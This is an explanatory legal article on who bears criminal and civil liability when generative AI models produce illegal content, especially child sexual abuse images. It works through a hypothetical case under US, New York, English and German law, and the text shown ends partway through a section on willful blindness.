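# Who is liable when AI models generate illegal content: users, fine-tuners, model developers and hosts

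## Who takes part when an AI model produces illegal content?

Liability for AI-generated content is the legal responsibility that people and companies bear when an AI model produces something the law forbids, such as a sexual image of a child or a false accusation against a named person. A generative model is a computer program that turns a request, called a prompt, into new text, images, sound or video. A court cannot fine or imprison the program, so liability has to fall on the people and companies involved, and there are usually several.

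*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes a supply chain of eight stages, from the works that people create, through the training of a model, to the finished output and later adjustments. The paper is about copyright, but two of its observations apply to any illegal output. The party that adapts a model may not be the party that first trained it, and a model is "an inert artifact" that produces nothing until somebody puts it into working software.

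Five roles matter for liability. The developer trains the original, or base, model and decides whether and how to release it. A fine-tuner trains that model further, or makes an add-on for it, to change what it produces. A host, such as Hugging Face, stores model files that other people made and lets the public download them. An operator runs a model on its own servers and offers it as an app or website. The user asks for the content. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, divides the roles in much the same way but cautions that one company may hold several at once. For instance, a host that lets visitors try models on its own site can monitor their use much as an operator can.

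### Open weights and closed services

What each party can do depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns a prompt into an output. Some developers keep the weights private and let people use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, describes three consequences of publication. Anyone can customise the model, with far less money and skill than it takes to train a new one, and can remove its safeguards in the process. The developer loses control over users and can no longer observe them. People can also run the model on their own machines, where monitoring is much harder.

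Publishing a model is also nearly irreversible. A host can take a file down, but anyone who has already downloaded it can share it by other routes. NTIA adds that legal demands to remove a model work better against large models, which tend to run in commercial data centres. Such demands do little about the many open models that, as Partnership on AI notes, run on fairly inexpensive hardware.

Users of a closed service can still get round its safeguards by rewording their requests or, where the company allows it, by fine-tuning the model through the interface. But the company can watch for abuse, close accounts and repair a safeguard for everyone at once. The same firm usually develops and operates a closed model, but with open weights, people who don't know each other do different parts of the work. The table below assumes that the developer has published the weights.

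| Role | What it controls | What it can see | What it can still change after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, built-in safeguards, testing, the decision to release | Its own test results and public reports of misuse | Later versions and licence terms, but no copy that someone has already downloaded |
| Fine-tuner | The added training material and the description of the adapted version | Public comments and complaints | Its own page and later versions |
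| Host | Which files it lists and what rules it sets for uploaders | Files, descriptions and complaints, but not what people do with a download | It can delist a model or close an uploader's account |
| Operator | Which model it runs, its filters, who may have an account | Prompts and outputs, if it looks | Nearly everything, including whether the service stays open |
| User | The request, any photograph supplied, what happens to the result | The result | Whether to delete the result or share it |

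### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company trains an image model and publishes its weights. It has removed much of the sexual material from the training data, and its licence forbids illegal use. A hobbyist trains the model further on adult pornography, so that it readily produces explicit images, and publishes the adapted version with a description that mentions only adults. A platform hosts the file among many thousands of others. A user downloads it, takes a photograph of a neighbour's 13-year-old daughter from social media, and makes a sexual image of her on a home computer. In a second version, an operator has put the hobbyist's model behind a website, and the user uploads the photograph there instead of downloading the model.

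The child in the case is real because that affects whether the First Amendment protects possession of the image. Jankowicz (2026), in *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims*, reports that the Seventh Circuit, a US appeals court, ruled in August 2026 that the amendment protects the private possession at home of AI-made abuse images that depict no real person. Images of an identifiable child fall outside that protection, and prosecutors bring cases over them. Tech Times UK's *Washington Man Allegedly Used AI to Turn Hundreds of Children's Public Photos* (2026) describes one in which prosecutors accuse a 23-year-old of using an app to alter hundreds of photographs, some of them of minors, and of possessing the results.

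The neighbour is also realistic. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, a page from the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, counts more than 275 direct victims of AI-made abuse images in 2024 and 2025. In many of those cases, the offender was someone in the child's life. The hobbyist's part is realistic too. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), from the IWF, the British hotline that finds and removes such material, reports that fine-tuned add-ons depicting one specific child now take minimal skill or money to make.

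### Crimes, civil wrongs and states of mind

The same image can lead to a criminal case, a civil case, or both. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can seek a prison sentence. In a civil case, the victim sues, usually for money or a court order to stop the conduct, and normally has to show only that their account is more likely true than not.

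*Mens Rea* (Foster, 2021), written for members of the US Congress, explains that a crime generally requires both a forbidden act and a guilty mind. What counts as a guilty mind varies by offence. Federal law has no uniform scale, and a commission that Congress set up in 1966 found 78 different terms for mental states in the main federal criminal code alone. Courts and scholars therefore often turn to the Model Penal Code, a model statute of 1962 that uses only four: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in *Borden v. United States* (2021), on FindLaw, ranks them in that order, from most to least culpable.

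A hobbyist who publishes an adapted model runs the risk that somebody will use it to make abuse images. A negligent hobbyist never thinks about that risk, although a reasonable person would have seen that it was substantial and unjustifiable. A reckless one sees the risk and publishes anyway. A hobbyist who acts with knowledge is practically certain that somebody will make such images, and one who acts with purpose wants that to happen. Kagan's opinion illustrates the difference between purpose and knowledge with two drivers. A driver who steers at a hated neighbour acts with purpose. A getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in the road and keeps going acts with knowledge, because he would prefer a clear road but knows the car will hit the pedestrian. Strict liability requires even less than negligence, since the state of mind is irrelevant.

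An offence may require different states of mind for the act, its result, and the surrounding circumstances, such as the age of the person in an image. For a circumstance, the Model Penal Code treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, unless the person actually believes otherwise. The doctrine of willful blindness starts from that idea. Scale also complicates the question of knowledge for AI. A developer whose model has a million downloads may be practically certain that some stranger will misuse it, while knowing nothing about any particular stranger. The definitions don't settle whether that is knowledge in the relevant sense, and the developer's liability can depend on the answer.

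Federal crimes are rarely based on negligence, Foster notes, and when a statute doesn't specify a mental state, courts typically require at least knowledge of the facts that make the conduct wrongful. In civil cases, negligence is often enough. A merely careless developer therefore faces a much greater risk of being sued by a victim than of being prosecuted.

Liability may also be direct or secondary. The user who makes the image commits the forbidden act and is directly liable. Secondary liability reaches someone who contributes to another person's wrong, for example by intentionally helping them (aiding and abetting). Parties other than the user can also face direct liability. A victim might claim that the developer aided the user's wrong and, separately, that the developer was careless in releasing the model without proper tests. The second claim is for direct liability. A legislature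 can also make supplying a tool an offence in itself. In the website version of the case, it is arguable who made the image, since the operator's servers generated it at the user's command.

In civil claims, and for crimes defined by a harmful result, courts test causation in two steps. They first look for a cause in fact, usually by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. They then ask whether that conduct was a proximate cause. Events have many causes, and the Supreme Court, as quoted by the Federalist Society, describes a proximate cause as one with a sufficient connection to the result.

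The ordinary test of causation fails when many people each contribute a little to the same harm. According to SCOTUSblog's page on *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the defendant had pleaded guilty to possessing abuse images, two of which showed the woman who sought restitution. Her images had circulated through a large, loose network, and according to the Court's summary on vLex, nobody could prove that her losses would have been smaller without this one man. By five votes to four, the Court held him liable only for the consequences of his own conduct, not for what others had done. Causation is also hard to establish in the hypothetical case, because the user might have picked another model if the developer had not released this one. The user's free decision to commit a crime also gives a court some reason to call the developer's part too remote from the harm, but that reason is weaker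 the more foreseeable the crime was.

### The kinds of illegal output

Four kinds of output recur in disputes over AI. The most serious is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Non-consensual intimate images are sexual pictures, real or faked, made or shared without the consent of the person shown. An infringing copy reproduces a protected work without permission or legal excuse. Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT 3.5 generated a false claim that a court had found Lemley, a law professor, liable for misappropriating trade secrets.

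Each party's role depends on the kind of illegal content. A model can produce a false accusation in response to an innocent question, so there may be no guilty user. An infringing picture may result as much from the developer's choice of training data as from the prompt. Sexual images nearly always involve a user who wants them, so they raise especially clearly the problem of helping another person do wrong.

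Most of the evidence concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM), partly because US online services must report the CSAM they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). No comparable duty produces figures on defamation or copying. An abuse image of a real child is also easier to classify than defamation or copying, where a court must first examine whether the statement is true or whether the copy has a legal excuse.

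NCMEC's counts of reports linked to generative AI need careful reading because the reports cover very different cases. NCMEC received 4,700 such reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. An earlier version of its page gave 1.5 million for 2025, but 1.1 million of those came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing that investigators could act on. Of the remaining 400,000, only about 7,000 concern users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM. About 30,000 concern attempts to make it with an uploaded file and a written prompt, and another 145,000 concern users who put an existing abuse file through an AI tool without a written prompt. About 12,000 concern material that companies found in training data, and more than 200,000 give too little information to tell how AI was involved. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives a total of 21.3 million reports of all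 kinds for 2025, of which the 400,000 make up about 2 percent.

IWF likewise says AI material is a comparatively small share of what it handles. It confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, and girls appeared in 97 percent of the images. But the number of images is growing. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

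The weakness of these totals for questions of liability is that none of them shows which model made an image, who had adapted that model or where the user got it. The totals probably also lean toward online services, since a company can report only what passes through its own systems, and an image made on a home computer is counted only if it surfaces later. Companies also often fail to label the AI-made files they do see. Between 2023 and 2025 they marked about 11,000 files as AI-made, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000.

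### Culpability and the power to prevent harm

In the hypothetical case, the user has by far the most culpable intent. But the threat of prison did not stop the user, and other parties might have prevented the image only at earlier stages. The developer could have kept pictures of children apart from adult sexual material in the training data, as Partnership on AI recommends. The hobbyist could have tested the adapted version before publishing it, and the host could have checked it before listing it. Such checks were awkward when the obvious way to find out whether a model could make illegal images was to generate some, but WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, from July 2026, describes an audit technique that avoids this. An operator has the most direct means of prevention because it can screen both the photograph and the result. In November, OpenAI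 (2026) documented one such screening tool, a classifier that detects CSAM images.

All of these measures can fail. A fine-tuner can train back in what the developer left out, and Partnership on AI concedes that research on safeguards that resist removal is at an early stage. The developer's choices still affect every later copy, but the developer has never heard of this user or this child, and the host has perhaps seen a file name and a description. Open release therefore tends to separate the people who could have reduced the risk from the people whose guilt a prosecutor could prove. On the operator's website, one company is in both positions, because it receives the photograph and the request and also controls the machine.

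Dries Buytaert, founder of the web publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that each party should answer for the decisions it controls: the developer for testing and release, the distributor for the origin and integrity of files, the builder of a product for how it works, and the user for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where the law sets duties for carmakers and drivers and, in many states, makes a bar liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. This seems right as a guide to where regulation should place duties. But control alone cannot determine liability, because merely being able to stop a stranger's crime is not a crime. Buytaert also accepts that control is not the only thing that matters.

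A rule that held only the guilty liable could leave the child without compensation, because the user may have no money, and it would give nobody further up the chain a legal reason to spend money on safeguards. Henderson and colleagues reject both blanket immunity for AI companies and broad liability. They want courts to examine the technology closely enough to reward specific investments in making models safer.

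## When does helping with someone else's offence make the helper liable?

In the hypothetical case, the user commits the offence and everyone else at most helps. Under section 2 of the US federal criminal code, anyone who aids and abets any federal crime is punishable as though they had committed it themselves. A developer who aided and abetted the user's crime would therefore face the same range of sentences as the user. But the rule covers much less than what people ordinarily call "helping".

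The Supreme Court gave the modern statement of the elements in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). Justus Rosemond took part in a small marijuana sale in which the buyer ran off with the drugs and somebody on the sellers' side fired a gun. Prosecutors argued that Rosemond had either fired it or aided whoever did. *Reading Rosemond*, a law review article on the case, quotes the Court's test, under which a person is liable "if (and only if)" he takes an affirmative act in furtherance of the offence and intends to facilitate its commission. The act may be minor and contribute to only one part of the crime, but the intent must extend to all of it. The Court therefore required proof that Rosemond knew in advance that a companion would carry or use a gun. He had to know early enough to withdraw, according to FindLaw's summary of the decision.

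For a helper to be liable, somebody must also commit the offence. If the image in the hypothetical case showed no real child and the user kept it at home, the Seventh Circuit's August 2026 ruling would protect the possession, so nobody could be liable for aiding it.

Rosemond had joined a drug deal, so nobody doubted that he wanted the sale to succeed. A developer or a host is more like a shopkeeper. Justice Kagan, who wrote the opinion, said in a footnote that she took no view on whether a gun dealer is liable for selling to a criminal while knowing but not caring how the buyer will use the gun.

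### Suppliers who know that some customers are criminals

In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court took its standard for suppliers from Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1938 that an aider must participate in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". In the Model Penal Code's terms, this requires purpose, not just knowledge. Two years later, Hand applied the idea to merchants whose sugar and yeast had gone to illegal distilleries. In his view, sellers are liable only if they do something to promote the crime and make it their own.

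In a 1943 case, a mail-order pharmacy called Direct Sales did enough to be liable. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times the usual amount of the drug. It gave him special discounts on his largest orders, used high-pressure sales methods, and carried on after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

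The plaintiffs in the Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) had nothing of that kind. A gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a statute that allows civil claims against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. They alleged that ISIS used the platforms to recruit and raise money, that the companies knew this, and that their algorithms recommended ISIS material to interested users. All nine justices rejected the claim.

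The Supreme Court treated knowledge and assistance as a sliding scale, so weaker proof of one requires stronger proof of the other. The companies knew generally that they played some part in ISIS's activities, but they gave the group the same service as everyone else, their algorithms worked the same way whatever the content, and nothing connected the platforms to the planning of this attack. The claim therefore rested on the companies' failure to remove accounts. The plaintiffs identified no duty to remove them, and even with such a duty, inaction this distant from the attack would not have been knowing and substantial help. The Court reasoned that otherwise a telephone company would be liable for every crime that it knew its customers were planning and failed to stop.

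A helper can still be liable for crimes without knowing their details. The framework in *Taamneh* comes from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 appeals court decision about a woman who lived with a professional burglar, kept his accounts and handled the proceeds. The court held her liable for a murder he committed during one of the burglaries, although she knew nothing about it, because her help was so regular and deliberate that it extended to the whole enterprise. An operator that built its business around people who want abuse images would resemble her far more than Twitter.

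*Smith & Wesson* applied the same ideas to a supply chain, which makes it the closest of these cases to open-weight AI. Mexico's government sued seven American gunmakers over weapons that had reached drug cartels. A federal statute bars most suits against gunmakers for what criminals do with guns, but it makes an exception if the maker knowingly broke a law on gun sales, including by aiding a dealer's illegal sale. Mexico therefore had to make a plausible case that the gunmakers had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers.

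The Supreme Court accepted that some dealers sold guns to traffickers and that the gun makers knew it, but it unanimously rejected Mexico's complaint. Because the complaint identified no particular illegal sale, Mexico had to allege help that was "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". The makers sold to wholesalers, who sold to dealers, and Mexico gave no reason to think that the makers or wholesalers usually learned which dealers were breaking the law. By Mexico's own account, the makers treated those dealers the same as honest ones. They could have banned bulk sales or monitored the dealers, but failing to do so was an omission, and omissions rarely amount to aiding. The Court also rejected Mexico's arguments about design, because many lawful buyers liked the same military-style rifles as the cartels, and a maker doesn't join in a crime by failing to develop serial numbers that can't be removed.

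A lawyer for an AI developer could adopt most of this reasoning almost unchanged. The developer of an open-weight model is two or three steps from the user and cannot name one offender. Leaving sexual material in the training data looks like a design choice that appeals to lawful customers, and leaving out a filter looks like an omission. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the Court gave omissions especially little weight in an industry that was already highly regulated, and not every AI company is in such an industry. The decision also depends heavily on what the gunmakers could not see, whereas an operator with a log of prompts can see what its users request. The Court did not settle whether selling to a known offender on ordinary terms could ever be enough for liability, saying only that this is "far from clear".

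### Backpage and FedEx

Companies rarely write down that they want crimes to succeed, so prosecutors have to infer a company's purpose from its conduct. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability and generative AI, compares two US prosecutions of businesses that knew about their customers' crimes.

Backpage was a classified advertising site that the Justice Department called the leading forum for prostitution ads. In 2018 the department seized the site and indicted seven people under a statute that requires intent to promote or facilitate unlawful activity, which is close to the intent needed for aiding and abetting. The indictment alleged that staff removed explicit language from ads and then published them, coached advertisers on rewording ads to pass moderation, and capped the number of alerts the company sent to NCMEC. It also alleged that the company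 deliberately pushed into the market after its competitor Craigslist closed its adult section. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty and testified. In 2023 a jury convicted three other executives, but it convicted one of them, co-founder Michael Lacey, only of money laundering.

Prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for online pharmacies that sold them without valid prescriptions. According to the indictment, two federal agencies and Congress had warned the company repeatedly, and it kept shipping even after some pharmacy owners were arrested and convicted. UPS paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. FedEx went to trial in 2016, and the government dropped the case on the fourth day. The judge had earlier doubted that prosecutors could prove intent, and had asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had dealt with FedEx regularly and never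 told it to stop.

Just Security attributes the different outcomes partly to how specific the help was. Backpage's staff worked on individual ads, whereas FedEx moved parcels. Who the help served also mattered. Advice on getting a prostitution ad past a moderator is useful only to people placing such ads, but FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service it gave every shipper. Backpage had also shaped its product and strategy around illegal ads, while online pharmacies were a small fraction of FedEx's business.

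The pattern in these two cases is fairly convincing because the same considerations decided *Direct Sales*, *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*. The two cases alone would be weak support for a general rule, particularly since one ended without a verdict and the government never explained why. For AI, the pattern suggests that prosecutors would look for a fine-tuner who advises users on defeating an age filter, or an operator that loosens its safeguards because abusers are good customers. Just Security concludes that secondary liability is narrow and depends on affirmative choices of that sort.

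Justice Department policy currently supports the same conclusion. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its criminal division, said in a speech that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", and that developers of neutral tools should not generally be held responsible for other people's misuse of them. He was addressing the cryptocurrency industry but described the law as technology neutral. The speech does not bind courts or state prosecutors, and a later administration can abandon the policy. The policy also protects only developers of neutral tools, which excludes those who train a model to depict children sexually.

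The Tornado Cash case shows that a helper's liability can depend on the charge. Tornado Cash is software that mixes cryptocurrency from many people so that outsiders cannot easily trace it, and thieves used it to launder money. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of its founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions, which came closer to accusing him of joining in his users' crimes. The offence he was convicted of concerns running the business itself, and knowing that the business moves criminal money can be enough for liability. In 2024, a Dutch court convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to more than five years in prison.

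### Copyright after *Cox v. Sony*

A single rule on aiding covers all federal crimes, but civil law has no equivalent. When Congress wants helpers to pay damages, it ordinarily says so in the statute, and the Copyright Act has no such provision. Courts have nonetheless long held some helpers liable for copyright infringement. The Supreme Court sharply narrowed that liability on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

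Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a monitoring firm working for record companies sent it 163,148 notices, each linking illegal copying to a particular connection. Cox issued warnings and temporary suspensions, and after 13 notices a subscriber risked losing the service. In that period it cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox maintained that its warnings had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion for 10,017 works, or about $100,000 each. The appeals court set the amount aside but upheld contributory liability, reasoning that supplying a product while knowing the recipient would use it to infringe was enough.

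The Supreme Court reversed. It held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that a copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or that the service is tailored to it. Inducement means actively encouraging infringement, as the file-sharing company Grokster did by promoting its software as a tool for copying music. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial lawful use. Sony escaped liability for its Betamax video recorder in 1984 because people could use it to record a programme and watch it later. Internet access also has lawful uses, and Cox had not encouraged anyone to infringe, so its knowledge of infringement did not make it liable.

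Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the majority's reasoning. She argued that earlier cases had expressly left room for other common-law theories of liability, including aiding and abetting. She pointed out that under the majority's rule, a provider may sell a connection to a customer who says a competitor has just cut him off for piracy. She also warned that providers would lose their reason to run anti-piracy policies, because Congress had rewarded those policies with protection from a liability that now hardly exists.

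Her own test matters more for AI than her complaints about precedent do. She wrote that, at common law, a person who acts while substantially certain of a consequence may be treated as having intended it. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody with it, can be liable for aiding the shooting even if they didn't want anyone to be shot. But the certainty has to concern something specific. The notices Cox received identified only an internet connection, which might be used by a family, a university hall or a neighbour who knew the Wi-Fi password, and she thought the claim failed for that reason.

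An operator usually has no such gap, because it can tie a prompt to an account. If the same account asks for the same illegal thing every night, the operator knows about as much as Sotomayor would require. Under the majority's rule, that knowledge would still be irrelevant to a claim of contributory copyright infringement. *Cox* interprets copyright law and doesn't change the test for aiding a crime. Under that test, Sotomayor's reading and Learned Hand's could lead to different results for an operator that knows about the crime but is indifferent to it. Two justices have endorsed Sotomayor's reading, but both had joined a unanimous opinion the year before that used Hand's language.

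The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that the decision will make it harder to sue AI companies over their users' infringement, provided the companies only supply a tool and do not infringe themselves. The decision leaves vicarious liability in place. This applies to a defendant who profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to stop it, whatever the defendant knew. Cox avoided vicarious liability because subscribers paid a flat fee no matter what they did online, so an operator that charges for each image would have a weaker defence. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, complain that the majority "mangles the ordinary meaning" of intent. They have a point, because people do sometimes say that someone intends what they know for certain they will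 cause.

### Lower thresholds in New York and England

Some legal systems hold helpers liable even if they did not want the crime to happen. In New York, a person commits criminal facilitation if they give someone the means or opportunity to commit a crime, believe that person probably intends to commit one, and their help contributes to a felony (a serious crime). Indifference to whether the crime happens is no defence. The penalty is lower to reflect this, and the basic offence is a misdemeanour. A court cannot convict on the word of the person who received the help unless other evidence supports it.

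Federal law has no general offence of this kind. The commission that Congress set up in 1966 proposed one in its final report, but Congress never enacted it. The proposal would have punished anyone who knowingly gave substantial assistance to a person intending to commit a felony. In deciding whether help was substantial, courts would have considered how readily the same goods were lawfully available from others. If the proposal were law today, a developer would stress that factor, since a user who can't get one image model can generally download another.

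English law has two separate sets of rules. The traditional one makes a helper guilty of the crime that the other person commits. For about thirty years, courts had allowed a conviction where the helper merely foresaw that a companion might commit a further crime. In *R v Jogee* (2016), about a man who encouraged a friend who then stabbed someone to death, the UK Supreme Court held that this was wrong. The helper must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and foresight is only evidence of that intent. However, a helper can intend to assist without wanting the crime to happen. The judges gave the example of an arms supplier, who may intend to help a customer while it is still uncertain what the customer will do. English law is therefore stricter than Learned Hand was towards sellers who are indifferent to what their customers do.

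The Serious Crime Act 2007 goes further by creating offences of encouraging or assisting crime that apply even if nobody goes on to commit one. Section 44 requires an intention to encourage or assist. Section 45 requires only a belief that the offence will be committed and that one's act will assist it. Section 46 covers a person whose act could assist several offences and who believes that at least one of them will happen, without knowing which. The penalties for all three are tied to those for the offence assisted. The main protection for suppliers is section 50, which provides a defence if the defendant proves that they acted reasonably in the circumstances. Courts weigh the seriousness of the anticipated offence and the purpose for which the defendant claims to have acted.

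### Germany and conditional intent

In German law a helper must act intentionally to be liable, but intention includes conditional intent, which means foreseeing a result as possible and accepting it. Someone who foresees the same result but seriously trusts that it will not happen is only negligent. An indifferent supplier can therefore have the intent to aid a crime. This is why a group of prosecutors and academics asked whether the head of an AI company could be arrested for what users generate.

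*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) varies one property of a baseline scenario at a time. In the baseline, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and deliberately makes realistic CSAM with it. The provider applied state-of-the-art safeguards during training, has no control over the model after release, and did not mention CSAM in the terms of use. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars analysed each variation independently, then discussed their differing answers until they agreed.

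In the baseline case, the user is the main offender, and the person responsible for the model might be guilty of aiding. Only an individual can be guilty, because German criminal law does not punish companies. Both the offence and aiding it require intent, so carelessness is not enough. The variations therefore matter mostly as evidence of what the provider foresaw and accepted.

| Property | In the baseline | Effect of changing it |
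|---|---|---|
| Who modified the model | Nobody | If a third party did, liability for aiding moves mainly to whoever modified it last |
| General, human or non-human subject matter | General | None |
| Nudity as a stated purpose | No | Helps to prove intent; a stated CSAM purpose makes it clear |
| Terms of use forbidding CSAM | No | No protection, and possible evidence that the provider foresaw the risk |
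| Safeguards | State of the art | Outdated or missing ones may show that the provider accepted the risk |
| Form of release | Download | With an app or service, the provider may learn of misuse and then have to act |
| Images stored, shared or sold | No | Further offences if the provider knows; selling known CSAM could make it a main offender |
| Style of image | Realistic | Privately making plainly artistic images may be no offence, but the risk from sharing remains |
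| Location | Germany | Little protection, because German law on CSAM can reach conduct abroad |

The finding on terms of use is the oddest, because it seems to penalise a developer for writing down a sensible rule. Conditional intent requires that the developer both foresaw the illegal use and accepted it. A ban can show foresight, but it is weak evidence of acceptance. If anything, it suggests that the developer did not accept the illegal use, unless the developer did nothing else to prevent it. The finding is best read as meaning that a ban hurts the developer's defence only if good safeguards don't back it up.

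The standard for safeguards also changes over time. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues assess safeguards at the moment the user gains access to the model, which is the download for an open-weight model and every request for an online service. A model that was very well protected in 2024 could therefore expose its developer to liability in 2027 if it is still available and the state of the art has improved. They advise researchers to consider this before depositing a model in a permanent archive.

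The study interprets statutes, and when it was written, no criminal case against a provider of generative AI was known to be pending. It does cite a 1998 case in which a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a suspended two-year sentence because customers could reach CSAM through the company's internet service. A higher court overturned the ruling the following year.

German law also limits liability for aiding through the doctrine of neutral acts, which the study does not discuss by name. Courts developed it for everyday professional services, such as those of bank employees and lawyers. Such a service counts as aiding if the provider knows that the customer's sole aim is to commit an offence. A provider who merely thinks misuse is possible is normally not liable, unless the risk was so high that the provider was in effect supporting someone visibly inclined to crime.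 A developer who releases a general image model to the public has a good claim to this protection. The study seems to make a similar point when it says that safeguards may reduce the risk to a level "still tolerable under criminal law".

### Who is caught in the hypothetical case

The user is the main offender under all of these systems. The table gives the most likely answers for the others on the facts as stated. It assumes that making the image is a serious enough offence in each place, and it does not cover any direct liability of the operator for producing the image on its own servers.

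| Party | US federal aiding and abetting | New York facilitation | England, Serious Crime Act | Germany, aiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No | Unlikely | Possible, with a strong defence of reasonableness | Unlikely if safeguards were current |
| Fine-tuner | Probably not | Only with signs that a downloader meant to offend | Possible, with a weaker defence | Possible, and more likely than for the developer |
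| Host | No | Unlikely before a specific complaint | Possible, with a fair defence | Unlikely without knowledge of the file's misuse |
| Operator | Only if it knew of this user, and perhaps not then | Likely if it had seen the request | Likely if it was sure of abuse and had no filter | Likely if it accepted known misuse |

Some invented numbers help to explain the surprising difference between the English and American columns. Suppose a million people download the developer's model and one in 100,000 of them will use it to make abuse images. The chance that any given downloader is an offender is 0.001 percent, but the chance that at least one of the million is an offender is above 99.99 percent. New York's offence concerns the helper's belief about a person who intends a crime, so on its natural reading the chance for each downloader is the relevant one. Section 46 of the English act was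 written for helpers who don't know which offence will follow, and a prosecutor could argue that the chance for the whole group satisfies it. That argument may stretch the section further than Parliament intended, and in any case the section doesn't cover a developer who thinks only that abuse might happen. But a developer who predicted abuse in its own risk assessment would have to rely on section 50 and show that releasing the model was reasonable. The chance for the whole group carries almost no weight in US federal law, where the gunmakers were not accomplices even though they were practically certain that some dealers were selling to traffickers.

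A US court would probably not hold the hobbyist liable, because training a model on adult pornography is lawful, the model has many lawful users, and its description mentions only adults. It would be different if the hobbyist had answered a request for help with younger faces, because such help is specific and of little use to anyone with a lawful aim. In Germany, a prosecutor could argue that the hobbyist saw the risk and accepted it, based only on the facts that the hobbyist was the last person to modify the model, its purpose is nudity, and there is no sign that anyone tested it for child images. The obvious defence would be the doctrine of neutral acts.

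The operator's liability depends almost entirely on what it knew about this user. If an employee had seen the girl's photograph and the request and let the job run, New York's test would be easy to meet, and Sotomayor's reasoning would support a federal charge of aiding and abetting. In practice, a machine handles the request, often without any employee seeing it. An operator that never reads its logs can say it believed nothing about this user. How far that helps depends on when the law treats willful blindness as knowledge.

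## When does avoiding knowledge count as having it?

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, a court can treat someone who deliberately avoided confirming a fact as though they had known it, which limits what an operator can gain by never reading its logs. English judges established the doctrine in the nineteenth century, and in 1882 an American judge told a jury that a person may not close his eyes to information and then plead ignorance. The leading modern statement is in Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), a Supreme Court patent case about deep fryers.

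### The two-part test

*Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) concerned Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer that wanted to supply fryers to the American company Sunbeam. Pentalpha bought one of the French firm SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where they carried no US patent markings, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for US patents without telling him that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and gave a favourable opinion. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing its customers to infringe, a claim that requires knowledge of the infringement, and Pentalpha replied that it had not known about the patent.

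Eight of the nine justices ruled for SEB. Under the opinion, available on FindLaw, a defendant is willfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. The appeals court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability, and indifference requires no active effort. Pentalpha still lost under the stricter test. Its chief executive held numerous US patents and knew that goods made for overseas markets usually lack US markings. The justices could think of no reason to keep the lawyer uninformed except to be able to deny knowledge later.

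Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, writing that "Willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. He also objected that the Court seemed to approve the doctrine for every federal crime that requires knowledge without having heard from criminal defence lawyers. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the Court had never before held that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge.

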